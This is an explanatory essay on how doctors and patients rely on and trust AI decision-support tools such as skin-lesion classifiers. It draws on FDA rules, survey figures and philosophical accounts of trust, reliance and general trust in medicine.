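# Reliance, specific trust and general trust in AI decision-support tools

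## Decision-support tools and the people who depend on them

A decision-support tool is software that gives a person a prediction, a recommendation or a draft judgement and leaves the decision to that person. Banks use such tools to score loan applicants, law firms to estimate how a case will go, and hospitals to flag patients whose condition may be getting worse. Many of the newer tools are artificial intelligence (AI) in the sense that a program derived their rules from large numbers of past cases, instead of a person writing them by hand. The people who use these tools depend on them, and so do people who never see them, such as loan applicants and patients, though not all in the same way. Stephen Holland and David Stocks distinguished between reliance, specific trust and general trust in medicine, and later authors have applied the distinction to medical AI.

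Most of the literature is about medicine, where the term "decision support" is used loosely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices. Its guidance for software makers, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), acknowledges that people use the phrase for anything from reminders and documentation templates to diagnostic support. A reminder that a patient is due for a screening test rests on a guideline that the doctor can look up. The harder cases are tools whose output is a judgement about the patient.

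### A classifier and a language model

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into categories, usually by giving each a score. In the United States, classifiers for skin lesions have their own legal definition. The FDA order *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (March 2026) covers devices that use a software algorithm to analyse a lesion's optical or other physical properties and return a classification. It applies to two existing products, MelaFind, which images the lesion in several bands of light, and Nevisense, which measures the skin's electrical impedance. A doctor trained in skin cancer may use such a device only on a lesion that already looks suspicious, and may not use it as a standalone diagnostic or to confirm a diagnosis. Another device, DermaSensor, combines light measurements with machine learning and is meant for physicians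 who are not dermatologists, according to a device summary on the website of Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy.

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce written replies to text. A doctor can type in a patient's symptoms and laboratory values and get back a list of possible diagnoses, with a paragraph on each. She can then ask why lupus is missing from the list. The model may not give a score, and rewording her question can change the answer.

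US law treats skin-lesion classifiers and diagnostic language models differently because the rules depend on the software's inputs. Software that analyses a medical image is a device, so the maker of a skin-lesion classifier needs FDA clearance before selling it. Software that suggests diagnoses to a professional from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values can be exempt from the device rules, provided (among other conditions) that the professional can "independently review the basis" of each suggestion and so need not rely primarily on it. FDA does not think this condition holds for urgent decisions, since the doctor would have no time for the review. A language model could qualify for the exemption when decisions are less urgent, though a doctor may not really be able to review the basis of its suggestions. If it does qualify, it can be sold without a regulator examining its accuracy,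 and catching its errors depends on the doctor's own review.

How many professionals use decision-support tools depends on what counts as use. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February of that year. Its headline figure of 81% measures "awareness or use" and includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The survey found that 72% reported using at least one application, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. Much of this use was for reading and paperwork, with 39% using AI for summaries of research and standards of care and 30% for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Only 17% used it to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The figures are self-reported, and the association changed its questions between surveys, so these growth figures are approximate.

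The usage figures for conversational tools are less reliable. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, repeats an estimate that 40% of US doctors use OpenEvidence, a platform that answers doctors' medical questions, every day. The estimate is the company's own, and it is hard to reconcile with the survey unless nearly every doctor who reads AI summaries of research reads them on OpenEvidence daily, or many doctors reported their use of it under another category.

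### A mole rated 0.8

In an invented case, a man shows his dermatologist a mole on his back that has changed shape. She finds it suspicious and photographs it through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier for skin. A tool analyses the photograph and puts the probability that the mole is malignant at 0.8. She has to decide whether to cut the mole out and send it to a pathologist, or to look at it again in three months.

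The tool's score of 0.8 has a definite meaning only for a particular population. If the tool's scores are accurate, about 80 of every 100 moles with this score are malignant among patients like those in the developer's tests. If one mole in five in those tests was malignant, the photograph raised the odds of malignancy from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. In a clinic where only one suspicious mole in twenty is malignant, the same photograph raises the odds from 1:19 to 16:19. The correct probability there is about 0.46, but the tool still shows 0.8. To interpret the score, the dermatologist has to know whom the developer tested and how closely her own patients resemble them.

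### Opacity

Neither the dermatologist nor the developer can normally say why a mole scored 0.8 rather than 0.3. With a paper checklist that gives points for an uneven outline, several colours and width, anyone can add up the points again and see which item made the difference. An image classifier, by contrast, is usually a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic. The photograph enters as a grid of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the incoming numbers by stored values called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the results on. The last layer converts the results into a score between 0 and 1.

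The weights start as random numbers. During training, the developer runs the network on thousands of photographs with known diagnoses, and after each batch an automatic procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the scores become useful. But no person chose the weights, there are often millions of them, and a single weight rarely corresponds to anything a dermatologist would recognise, such as a ragged edge.

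An AI system is opaque, or a "black box", when there is no account of its calculations that is both accurate and short enough for a person to follow. Even the developer, who can print every weight and redo every multiplication, lacks such an account. Outsiders often can't see even the weights or the training data, because companies keep them secret.

An opaque tool can still be consistent. The FDA notes that the algorithms in MelaFind and Nevisense do not change with clinical use, and a fixed classifier will normally give the same photograph the same score every time. Language models tend to be less consistent, because developers commonly build some randomness into the choice of words and a company may replace the model without changing the web page. A language model can also produce reasons for its suggestions, but the same opaque process produces both.

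### What each party can check

Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, mention the idea that the relationship between patient and physician is becoming a triad, with AI as the third member. That picture leaves out the company that built the tool and the hospital that bought it, though much of the checking won't happen unless they do it.

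The developer can check the most, because it has the training photographs and can compare the tool's scores with biopsy results for moles not used in training. The FDA requires evidence that doctors are more accurate with a skin-lesion device than without it. The device must also have a sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions it catches) of at least 90% for lesions with a high potential to spread, unless the developer can justify a lower figure on clinical grounds. The developer must break down its results by age, body site and skin type.

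The developer cannot see from its own premises how doctors use the device in the clinic. FDA concedes that the accuracy of doctors who use it may change over time, or may differ from what studies of old cases showed, and it requires surveillance after sale unless the earlier data satisfy it. Most members of its advisory panel had wanted more evidence from real-world use before FDA settled the rules. FDA went ahead, partly on the ground that the device only supplements a doctor's judgement, an argument that depends on doctors judging for themselves.

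The hospital can read the developer's results, buy the right cameras, train its staff and compare the tool's scores with its own pathology reports. It usually cannot inspect the training data, and its own records may contain too few cases to judge the tool. In a clinic that sees 20 melanomas a year, a tool with 90% sensitivity would catch 18 on average, and one with 80% sensitivity would catch 16. Chance alone produces differences of that size from one year to the next, so the clinic could use the worse tool for years without noticing. Understandably, 88% of the physicians in the AMA survey called it important that a trusted outside body validate a tool and keep monitoring it.

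The dermatologist can check things that never reach the software. She can feel the mole, compare it with the others on the man's back, ask about his family and make sure the photograph is in focus. She can also read the label, which under the FDA order must describe the patients in the training data and name any groups for whom the device may perform poorly or has not been validated. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues (2025) propose that the tool itself also signal when it cannot give an accurate answer for a particular patient.

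But she cannot tell from the 0.8 whether it is one of the tool's mistakes. A biopsy will settle that for the moles she removes. For the moles she leaves alone, a mistake comes to light late or never, so she learns much more from experience about the tool's false alarms than about its misses. The writers whom Schuitmaker and colleagues reviewed nevertheless expect physicians to evaluate a tool's output and detect its errors, but they disagree about how much of its inner workings physicians need to understand. Training is also patchy. In the AMA survey, 27% of physicians had received no training in AI, and only 11% of those with some training had received a lot.

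The patient can check almost nothing. He knows when the mole changed, he can see whether the doctor examined it with care, and he can ask for a second opinion. The label addresses doctors, and he may not know that a tool played any part. The AMA asked physicians to rank seven regulatory measures by how far each would raise their own trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it, and a duty to disclose AI use to patients came last on average. (The question concerned the physicians' own trust, so the answer does not show that they would rather keep patients in the dark.)

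The dermatologist depends on the tool in that she counts on its output of 0.8 to track malignancy in men like this patient. She cannot verify this herself, so she also depends on the developer to have tested the tool honestly and on the hospital to have installed it competently. Her dependence is fairly narrow because it concerns one number, and she has other evidence to consider alongside it.

The patient depends on all of this indirectly, and he depends on her as well. He counts on her to notice if the score does not fit what she sees, and to weigh facts the score leaves out. He may take blood thinners, for example, or his brother may have died of melanoma, so that three months of waiting would be hard on him. No accuracy figure for the tool measures how well she weighs such facts.

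### Explanation and calibrated reliance

An explanation is information given with an output about why the tool produced it, such as a heat map over one edge of the mole or a sentence naming the features that raised the score. Test results show how often the tool is right, but not why this mole got 0.8. When the FDA asks software makers to disclose the basis of a recommendation, it wants both kinds of information: how the developer built and validated the algorithm, and how its logic applied to the patient in question.

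*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, defines over-reliance as following a tool's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance as rejecting advice when it is right. The FDA calls the human tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions automation bias, and expects it to grow when a decision is urgent. These definitions concern behaviour. Following advice is worth distinguishing from reliance as an attitude, though many experimenters use one word for both, because a doctor may follow advice she does not count on at all if the hospital's rules require it.

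The definitions also fit yes-or-no advice better than a probability. If a tool gives a mole a 0.8 probability of being cancerous and the mole turns out to be benign, the tool has not necessarily been wrong, since two in ten such moles should be benign. Someone has to set a threshold for action, such as removing every mole rated above 0.3, before there is advice to follow or reject.

Reliance is calibrated when it matches how dependable the tool is, so that the user follows good advice and rejects bad advice. Suppose a tool's advice is right in 90 cases out of 100. A doctor who always follows it over-relies in ten cases, while a doctor who always does the opposite under-relies in 90. Always following the tool is the better policy, but Raees and Papangelis would call it mere compliance, because the doctor is not telling good advice from bad. To be right in more than 90 cases, she has to reject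 more bad recommendations than good ones, even though she cannot follow how the tool works.

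## Three attitudes: reliance, specific trust and general trust

The distinction between reliance, specific trust and general trust comes from a paper about doctors and patients, *Trust and Its Role in the Medical Encounter* (Holland and Stocks, 2017). Holland and Stocks ask what trust is and how much of it medicine needs. They find the common claim that trust is central to medicine too vague to be useful. In their view, a patient can take any of these three attitudes to a doctor, and whether a consultation succeeds depends partly on the patient taking the right one. They think philosophers have got stuck analysing trust partly because some writers only hint at these distinctions and others ignore them.

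### What the attitudes consist in

Reliance is the most ordinary of the three. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, summarise the scheme and describe reliance as the everyday expectation that a doctor is competent and will apply professional standards. Patients rely on hospital procedures in the same way. Suppose the dermatologist of the invented patient discussed earlier has removed his mole. The patient now relies on the pathology laboratory to keep the samples apart and read his slide correctly, as it does for everybody else. He has never met the pathologist, and he doesn't need the pathologist to know anything about his life. If the report arrives a week late, he will be annoyed and may complain, but he is unlikely to think that anyone has wronged him in particular.

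According to Mattioli and Pelillo's summary, specific trust arises when a patient is more vulnerable. He has to believe that the doctor will consider his individual needs, particularly when the right treatment is uncertain. Suppose the pathologist reports a borderline result, and competent dermatologists could disagree about whether to cut out more skin or monitor the scar. The man takes blood thinners, which makes surgery riskier, and his brother died of melanoma, which makes waiting harder. Professional standards permit either course, so he has to count on his dermatologist to weigh these things for him. If he later learns that she chose to wait because her operating list was full, he will feel let down by her, even though waiting was medically defensible.

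Two remarks that Holland and Stocks quote in their notes illustrate reliance without specific trust. The surgeon Denton Cooley, speaking of an implantable heart prosthesis, said he had felt it was partly his patriotic duty to see that the first attempt took place in the United States. A patient could count on Cooley's technique and still wonder whose needs the operation served. In a study of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, a health visitor explained that staff gave parents the official recommendation and the information, but that if parents asked for her personal view, she had to say she was not allowed to give it. Those parents could rely on the recommendation, but they had asked for her own judgement.

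General trust is an unconditional sense of safety, and Mattioli and Pelillo associate it with deeply vulnerable situations. Suppose that years later the man's cancer has spread and he is dying at home, under the care of a general practitioner (GP) who has known him for twenty years. He feels safe with her, but he cannot say what he is counting on her to do, because he does not know whether the next weeks will bring pain, confusion or a quarrel among his children about taking him to hospital.

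Holland and Stocks illustrate the failure of general trust with Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*. When Karenin begins to suspect his wife, he looks into an abyss, which they read as the disintegration a person senses when general trust breaks down. The dying man would be in a similar position if he discovered that his GP had been lying about his scans, because he would have lost more than his belief in what she told him about them.

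### Which attitude fits

Holland and Stocks argue that reliance is the appropriate attitude for most medical encounters. Some encounters require specific trust, and fewer require general trust, though those that do require it strongly. They picture the attitudes as a pyramid with reliance at the base, but warn that this could mislead because general trust is no nobler than reliance. Which attitude is better depends on the situation. A patient having his ears syringed does not need to feel unconditionally safe, while a dying patient may need more than competent service.

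Their evidence for the claim about general trust is partly personal. Stocks was at the end of a long career in general practice. In a note, they say that his first-hand experience motivated the research and supports the claim, but concede that this argument relies on who the author is. A GP is well placed to see that some patients need to feel safe with their doctor, but less well placed to judge whether his own patients were right to feel safe with him.

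Survey evidence gives the scheme some indirect support. *How patient-physician encounters in critical medical situations affect trust*, a national survey, examined seven markers of serious medical experience. Four were related to trust, either in the patient's own primary physician or in the profession. Minor surgery and referral to a specialist, two of the less threatening experiences, were not. This roughly fits the idea that trust matters mainly when a lot is at stake. But vulnerability did not always go with more trust, since two of the markers were associated with more trust and a third, which concerned medication, with less, possibly because the wording implied that the physician had prescribed the wrong drug. The survey also did not separate specific from general trust in Holland and Stocks's sense, so it cannot confirm the upper part of the pyramid.

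Real patients also mix the attitudes. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) recounts Mechanic and Meyer's interviews with seriously ill people. The interviewees stressed listening, concern and advocacy, which fits the idea that serious illness calls for trust. But they often judged a doctor's technical competence by reputation and by how the doctor treated them personally. If that is common, a kind manner can lead patients to rely on a doctor more than her skill justifies.

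Two case histories show why the distinction is useful. In *A conceptual analysis of trust in medicine*, Wolfensberger (2016) draws on more than thirty years as a head and neck cancer surgeon. In the 1970s, a woman with a lump in front of her ear hears that it is almost certainly benign, briefly consults her family and accepts surgery. Today's patient first has a scan and a needle biopsy, then asks whether the surgeon has seen such a tumour before, whether he has performed the operation, and perhaps whether he would recommend it if she had no private insurance. Wolfensberger reads all her questions as signs of mistrust, and admits that the general decline of trust leaves him feeling somewhat humiliated.

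Under Holland and Stocks's scheme, he has less reason to be hurt. The questions about the surgeon's experience are checks on competence, which a patient should want to know about before relying on someone. Only the question about insurance is about whether he has put her interests first. Well over nine in ten such lumps are benign, so reliance may be all the patient needs.

The first of two difficulties with the claim that reliance usually suffices is partly verbal. *Patient Knowledge and Trust in Health Care* acknowledges Holland and Stocks's claim but instead treats trust as a kind of action, that of leaving something valuable in others' control despite the risk. By that definition, the man with the mole trusts the pathology laboratory, and trust is everywhere in medicine. Holland and Stocks could accept this use of the word and still say that he need not believe the laboratory cares about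 him.

The other difficulty, a practical one, is that patients don't know in advance which kind of encounter they are in. The man went to have a mole looked at, which sounds like a matter for reliance, and left with a decision to make about cancer. If he had no reason to think that his dermatologist would consider his particular needs, he would have had to find a doctor who would when he already faced that decision. So even if reliance is the right attitude for most encounters, patients may need doctors to whom they could give specific trust at short notice.

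### Baier, Holton and Hardin

Philosophers had separated trust from reliance well before Holland and Stocks. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier points out that people can keep relying on others they no longer trust. After someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers may have to keep buying there, and they may count on new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They are then relying on other people's fear, whereas trust, for Baier, is reliance on other people's good will. Kant's neighbours, who set their day by his regular walks, relied on his habits. They would have been disappointed if he had slept in, but he would not have let them down, because he had never walked for their sake. Someone who trusts, by contrast, can be betrayed. Baier therefore first defines trust as accepting that others could harm us through ill will or indifference, while not expecting them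 to.

Baier also gives trust a structure, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. B usually has some discretion over how to look after C, but must recognise its limits. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he meant it. The specific trust that the patient places in his dermatologist is close to this. He leaves the treatment of his skin to her and expects her to use her judgement, but he would not expect her to write to his employer recommending lighter duties.

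Richard Holton distinguishes trust from reliance by how the trusting person is disposed to react. To rely on something is to plan on the supposition that it will happen, which one can do without believing that it will. Wolfensberger gives the example of planning a skiing trip on the supposition that a cough will have cleared up by the weekend. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* summarises Holton's view of trust as reliance from a participant stance. People take this stance towards those they hold answerable for how they treat others, and it includes a readiness to feel betrayed. A confidence trickster, for example, relies on his victim's greed. If the victim turns out to be honest, the trickster's plan fails, but he has no grounds for feeling betrayed.

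*Data over dialogue* (2025) presents Russell Hardin's condition for trust alongside Baier's. To trust someone in Hardin's sense, I must believe that her interests encapsulate mine, so that she has her own reason to take my interests seriously. Typically the reason is that she wants our relationship to continue.

The accounts lead to different conclusions about the same dermatologist. If she takes care over the man's case because she hopes to keep his whole family as patients, she meets Hardin's condition, but Baier would also ask whether she wishes him well. If she dislikes him and takes care out of duty, it is unclear whether she has good will towards him, a term Baier herself calls vague. Her motives matter less on Holton's account, in which the man trusts her if he counts on her and would feel betrayed by carelessness. Specific trust as Mattioli and Pelillo describe it also leaves the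 motive open, since a doctor can consider a patient's needs from affection, self-interest or duty.

All three philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) uses this distinction to argue that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. Holland and Stocks also distinguish specific trust from general trust.

### Whether specific trust needs reliance

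Holland and Stocks hold that the attitudes are related but that none reduces to another. Most clearly, specific trust requires reliance. A patient cannot trust his doctor to choose the treatment that suits him if he thinks she is incompetent, however much she cares. In their notes, Holland and Stocks quote Primo Levi's comment on a moving but misguided attempt to prevent an explosion, that "competence has no surrogates". They say the relation also helps explain why it seems natural to speak of trusting taxi drivers and plumbers, since people rely on them and so meet one of the requirements of trust, though not the others.

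Wolfensberger's definitions would make this relation impossible. He takes reliance to rest on perceived certainty, as when a cyclist relies on brakes that have never failed and does not think about failure. On his account, trust involves knowing about a risk and accepting it. If he is right, nobody can both rely on a doctor and trust her in the same matter, because nobody can overlook a risk and knowingly accept it. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises a different puzzle, that reliance responds to practical reasons and trust does not. A hiker with a broken ankle has an excellent reason to rely on the only doctor in the valley, but the lack of an alternative gives her no reason to trust him. *The Problem of Trust* similarly observes that circumstances can force a person to rely on someone, whereas trust involves willingness.

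Both puzzles depend on a sense of "reliance" that Holland and Stocks do not need. The hiker relies on the doctor in that she lets him set the ankle. But she may not count on him to do it well, and the lack of an alternative gives her no reason to think him competent or kind. If reliance means the attitude of counting on someone's competence and predictability, it responds to evidence much as trust does, and can form part of trust. Counting on someone also does not require the illusion of certainty that Wolfensberger describes. The man with the mole can count on the laboratory while knowing that laboratories occasionally mix up samples.

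Wolfensberger identifies a real exception regarding competence, since trusting someone not to lie requires no view about that person's skills. Such trust still requires expecting the person to behave predictably, so a weak form of Holland and Stocks's claim holds in this case too.

### Whether general trust is a separate attitude

Baier's formula, "A trusts B with C", suggests a way to do without general trust. A trusts B with C, then with D and E, until the list is so long that A simply speaks of trusting B. Wolfensberger goes further and denies that trust can be general. He argues that an expectation has to be an expectation of something, and that one can trust and distrust the same person about different things. For example, he trusts the medical judgement of a colleague who is a good surgeon and a habitual womaniser, but would never trust him to take his daughter camping.

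Karenin is a difficult case for this view. If his trust in his wife had been a list, suspicion about her fidelity should have removed only one entry. But several entries can depend on the same belief. Suppose a patient trusts his GP to prescribe carefully, keep his secrets and look after his children, all because he thinks she is a decent person. If she tells him one serious lie, he will stop trusting her to do any of these things, and we don't need a further attitude to explain why.

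This reply saves the list only by explaining its entries with something that is not on it, the patient's view of his GP as a person. That view can also extend his trust to things he has never considered. *Where the joy comes from*, a qualitative study of deep relationships between GPs and patients, found that patients' trust extended to the GP's practice and to other professionals the GP had recommended. A defender of the list could add "choosing specialists" as another entry, but if entries appear whenever a new matter comes up, something other than the list is producing them.

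Specific trust can be open-ended too, and general trust has some limits. A reader of Baier's paper suggested to her that a child whom a parent trusts to post a letter has no discretion. She answered that life is full of surprises, and that in Washington on Inauguration Day the mailboxes were sealed. Even a small errand can require judgement that nobody foresaw. The dying man's trust in his GP is general, but he would still be appalled if the GP rewrote his will.

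Specific trust seems to exclude anything outside the task unless something brings it in, which is why the babysitter may not paint the nursery, whereas general trust seems to include whatever comes up unless something rules it out. Baier concedes that her formula distorts some cases, in which one has to strain to find any definite C, and the dying man's trust in his GP looks like one of them. Holland and Stocks have the stronger argument on this point, though the attitude they describe may often grow out of many instances of specific trust that went well.

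General trust may not be a feeling, though the phrase "sense of safety" suggests that it is. Baier thought that trust has a special feel, which we notice most easily when it is missing, as when we move from a safe neighbourhood to a tense one. Lagerspetz and Hertzberg object that this example describes distrust, and that the feelings that would make up trust are generally hard to pinpoint. The same objection applies to Karenin's abyss, since it comes with the loss of trust. While the dying man trusts his GP, he may feel nothing in particular. He sleeps, and he does not check her prescriptions. General trust may be better described as freedom from a certain kind of vigilance.

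### Whether unconditional trust can be reasonable

Holland and Stocks cite Ludwig Wittgenstein's "A Lecture on Ethics", which describes an experience of feeling absolutely safe, whatever happens. Wittgenstein thought that these words, taken literally, were nonsense. A person can be safe from something in particular, as someone indoors is safe from being hit by a bus, but no one is safe from everything, and a dying patient plainly isn't. If general trust meant believing that nothing bad could happen, it would be a mistake in the cases where Holland and Stocks say that medicine needs it most.

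Wolfensberger supports this point with the example of a patient who has an incurable cancer and trusts her doctor to cure her. He quotes Lars Hertzberg's principle that trust can concern only what one can rightfully demand of another person, and nobody can rightfully demand a cure that does not exist. But this patient is mistaken about what doctors can do, and a person can have general trust without making that mistake. The dying man can know that he is dying and still feel safe from abandonment, lies, and pain that drugs could relieve. His GP can protect him from all three. Wolfensberger himself insists that trust concerns how a person acts, not how things turn out, so the man's trust can be sound even though every treatment has failed.

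Reasonable trust of this kind may be unlimited in scope, but it must respond to evidence. Baier's test requires good grounds for confidence in the other person's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. A man who went on feeling safe after learning that his GP was stealing his morphine would fail this test. *Where the joy comes from* shows how trust can be sweeping and still have grounds. One patient trusted the GP "100%", and another trusted the GP "implicitly" and added that the GP had earned it. However, the study looked only at relationships that were already deep, so it provides little evidence of how often patients give such trust to doctors who do not deserve it. *Too much medicine*, an article on trust in medical settings, warns that ill-founded trust can be profoundly harmful.

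A patient who arrives by ambulance has no long history with the doctor to go on, and he cannot simply decide to trust. *Before and beyond trust* cites Baier's remark that "Trust me!" is an invitation most of us cannot accept at will, without some cause. The patient has to look for other grounds, such as the hospital's standing or his opinion of doctors as a group. These are good grounds for reliance, since a profession can examine its members' competence. They are weaker grounds for believing that this particular doctor will stand by him whatever happens, so general trust in a stranger will usually go beyond the evidence, even when the patient badly needs that trust.

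### Other uses of "general trust" and "reliance"

In much survey research, "general trust" means what patients think of doctors as a group, which can cause confusion. Hall, Camacho and colleagues (2002), in *Trust in the Medical Profession*, built a scale to measure "general trust in physicians", as opposed to trust in a physician the patient knows. In 1999 they interviewed 502 American adults by telephone, all of whom had a regular physician or other health professional and some means of paying for care. They reduced 25 statements to 11, each scored from 1 to 5. The average total was 33.5, just above the midpoint of the possible range of 11 to 55. Respondents trusted their own physicians substantially more than physicians in general, and the two measures were only moderately correlated.

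Some of the statements sound much like Holland and Stocks. One of the original 25 reads "You have no worries about putting your life in the hands of doctors". But it is about doctors in general, most of whom the respondent will never meet. The dying man could answer "strongly disagree" and still feel entirely safe with his GP.

Hall and colleagues expected the statements in their scale to fall into different areas, including competence and fidelity, which is caring about the patient's interests. Instead, the answers formed a single factor. People who thought doctors skilful also tended to think them caring, and the only sign of a second factor seemed to reflect whether a statement was worded positively or negatively. If reliance concerns competence and specific trust concerns the patient's own needs, this result does not show that they are the same attitude, because two different attitudes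 can go together in most people, as height and weight do. The statements were also about doctors in general, and a respondent with no particular doctor in mind has little basis for distinguishing skill from concern.

The choice of trust measure affects the results. *How patients’ trust relates to their involvement in medical care* (2005) found that trust in the medical profession predicted all five outcomes studied, including willingness to follow a physician's recommendations and seeking professional help. Trust in the patient's own physician predicted none of them after adjustment for other factors. One of those factors was satisfaction with care, which may have absorbed some of the effect of trusting one's own doctor. Readers could easily misread the summary "general trust makes patients follow advice" as a claim about feeling unconditionally safe.

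Other fields use the words differently again. *Trust in healthcare before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that social scientists commonly distinguish between generalised trust, which is usually trust in people at large, particular trust in specific individuals, and institutional trust in bodies such as the police or the healthcare system. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) use trust "in general" to mean the background trust in most people and things without which nobody could take a taxi or pay a bill. They set it aside as irrelevant to AI and concentrate on trust "in a specific sense", meaning trusting a system to do a particular thing. This specific trust does not require a belief that anyone will consider one's individual needs, and Holland and Stocks would count much of it as reliance.

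Psychologists also measure a general propensity to trust, a trait that makes someone ready to trust a person or device before having much experience of them. Paaßen and colleagues mention several scales of trust in AI systems, including one by Moritz Körber that has a few items on propensity to trust automated technology. According to an article from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, a person's readiness to trust other people has most influence at a first meeting and weakens as the two interact. General trust in Holland and Stocks's sense tends to grow with interaction, since it is directed at one person and often takes years to form. A doctor with a high propensity to trust technology may be quick to try a new diagnostic tool without having general trust in anyone.

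"Reliance" is a more confusing term than "general trust" because its competing meanings are more similar. Experimenters often use it to mean following advice, and philosophers often use it in a similar way. *Data for sale* defines relying on someone to do something as acting as if they will do it. *Too much medicine* treats trust as a readiness to rely, which is its behavioural side, plus an attitude. Holland and Stocks treat reliance itself as an attitude.

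*Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* concludes that using an AI's advice does not establish confidence in the AI. Rejecting advice does not establish a lack of confidence either. A dermatologist may have complete confidence in a tool and still leave a mole it scored at 0.8 in place because the patient has refused surgery.

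## Which of the three attitudes a tool can be given

Holland and Stocks describe the three attitudes using things doctors do, such as applying professional standards, considering a patient's needs and standing by a dying patient. A skin-lesion classifier does none of these in the ordinary sense. Anyone who says that a dermatologist relies on her classifier, or that her patient trusts it, therefore has to show that it makes sense to have that attitude toward a program.

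*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychology of the subject, describes a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This finding is about how people see AI, and doesn't settle which attitudes a tool can be given. Everett and colleagues separate perceived trustworthiness from actual trustworthiness, meaning the features that make something worthy of trust, and either can occur without the other. For example, a frightened patient can feel unconditionally safe because of a lucky charm. So each attitude raises the separate questions of whether people have it towards tools and whether a tool could warrant it.

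### Reliance

Reliance is the easiest attitude to extend to a tool, because it requires only competent and predictable performance. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) observe in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* that people rely on seat belts and heating systems. Even Hatherley, who denies that anyone can trust an AI system, accepts that AI systems can be reliable. It is harder to say what evidence a user should want before relying on one.

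She should first want to know how accurate the tool was on cases like hers, and preferably how doctors did on the same cases. If the doctors and the tool assessed different moles, the tool may have done better only because its moles were easier. Comparisons on the same cases used to be rare. Hatherley cites a 2019 review whose search returned 31,587 articles, only 14 of which compared AI systems with clinicians on the same test data. The number of cases also matters. If a tool catches 18 of 20 melanomas, the standard 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 70% to 97%. If it catches 180 of 200, the interval narrows to about 85% to 93%.

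A test result also describes one version of a tool in one setting. Even a fixed classifier can become less accurate when a clinic buys a new camera or starts to see younger patients, and someone then has to repeat the tests. *Before and beyond trust* asks how anyone will monitor AI systems that change with use. It also reports a call for clinical trials to replace the usual retrospective studies, which run a tool on old cases.

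Known failures also help, because they show a user where to stop relying on the tool, but an average can hide them. Suppose that one melanoma in eleven in a developer's tests came from a patient with dark skin, and that the tool caught 60% of those and 93% of the rest. Its overall sensitivity would be 90%, a figure that would badly mislead a doctor with mostly dark-skinned patients. Paaßen and colleagues give the real example of face-recognition systems that performed differently by gender and skin colour. They add that people for whom a system works may never notice what they are counting on. In their view, someone who understands a system accurately will trust it with the tasks it was trained for and distrust it beyond them, so a person can both trust and distrust the same system.

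*Before and beyond trust* argues that relying on people also requires enforceable accountability, because self-interest, including the wish to avoid a penalty, secures their commitment. Penalties cannot motivate a classifier, so relying on one for years includes relying on its developer to maintain it, and the law affects how safe that is. The article reported in 2021 that English law seemed to protect technology companies while leaving clinicians answerable for defects in the AI systems they chose to use. Where that is so, the company has less legal incentive than the clinician to fix a defect, even though it is better able to do so.

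### The case against specific trust in a tool

Hatherley starts by distinguishing trust from reliance. A burglar relies on a homeowner to leave her house at the usual hour, while a man with a painful chronic illness trusts the GP who has looked after him for fifteen years. For Hatherley, the difference lies in the other party's motives, and an AI system has none. He quotes Russell Hardin, who said he would not, in the usual sense, trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to discover and serve his interests, though he might come to rely on it heavily.

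Hatherley also argues from obligation. A clinician who knows that a patient trusts her with a task acquires a duty at least to try. He allows for exceptions, such as a dermatologist whose friend trusts her to take out his wisdom teeth. Hatherley compares talk of trusting an AI system to talk of trusting the sun to rise. He argues that if a system misdiagnosed a patient who then died, it would be misguided to blame the system, and people would look to the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital instead.

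Zanotti and colleagues set out a type of argument that AI systems cannot be trustworthy. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or keeps moral obligations, and AI systems have no motives, goodwill or obligations. If the argument works, calling an AI system untrustworthy is just as much a mistake, because neither term applies to such systems. Zanotti and colleagues limit the claim about what AI systems lack to current systems, and treat artificial agents with free will and consciousness as conjecture.

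The argument from motives is weaker against specific trust than against trust as Baier or Hardin understood it, because specific trust leaves open why the doctor considers the patient's needs. In a thin sense, a program can consider those needs too. Suppose a mole has a 0.3 probability of being malignant. Removing it makes sense if the expected harm of leaving it is greater than the expected harm of needless surgery. If *L* is the harm of leaving a melanoma and *H* is the harm of needless surgery, the doctor should operate when the probability of malignancy exceeds *H*/(*H* + *L*).

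For an average patient, *L* might be four times *H*. The threshold is 1/5, or 0.2, and the mole should come out. Blood thinners might triple the harm of surgery, which raises the threshold to 3/7, or about 0.43, and favours waiting. If the same patient's brother died of melanoma, making a delay twice as bad for him, the threshold falls to 3/11, or about 0.27, and favours surgery again. Software can make this calculation for every patient, and its recommendation will change with the patient's needs.

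However, someone has to decide that the brother's death doubles the harm of a delay, and to notice needs for which the program has no field. A conversational assistant may find out more than a form because it can ask open questions. But the patient who gives specific trust also counts on someone answerable to him. His dermatologist lets him down if she delays surgery because her operating list is full, whereas if the program contains a wrong weight, his complaint is against the clinic or the developer rather than the program. Hatherley's argument from obligation is therefore stronger here than his argument from motives.

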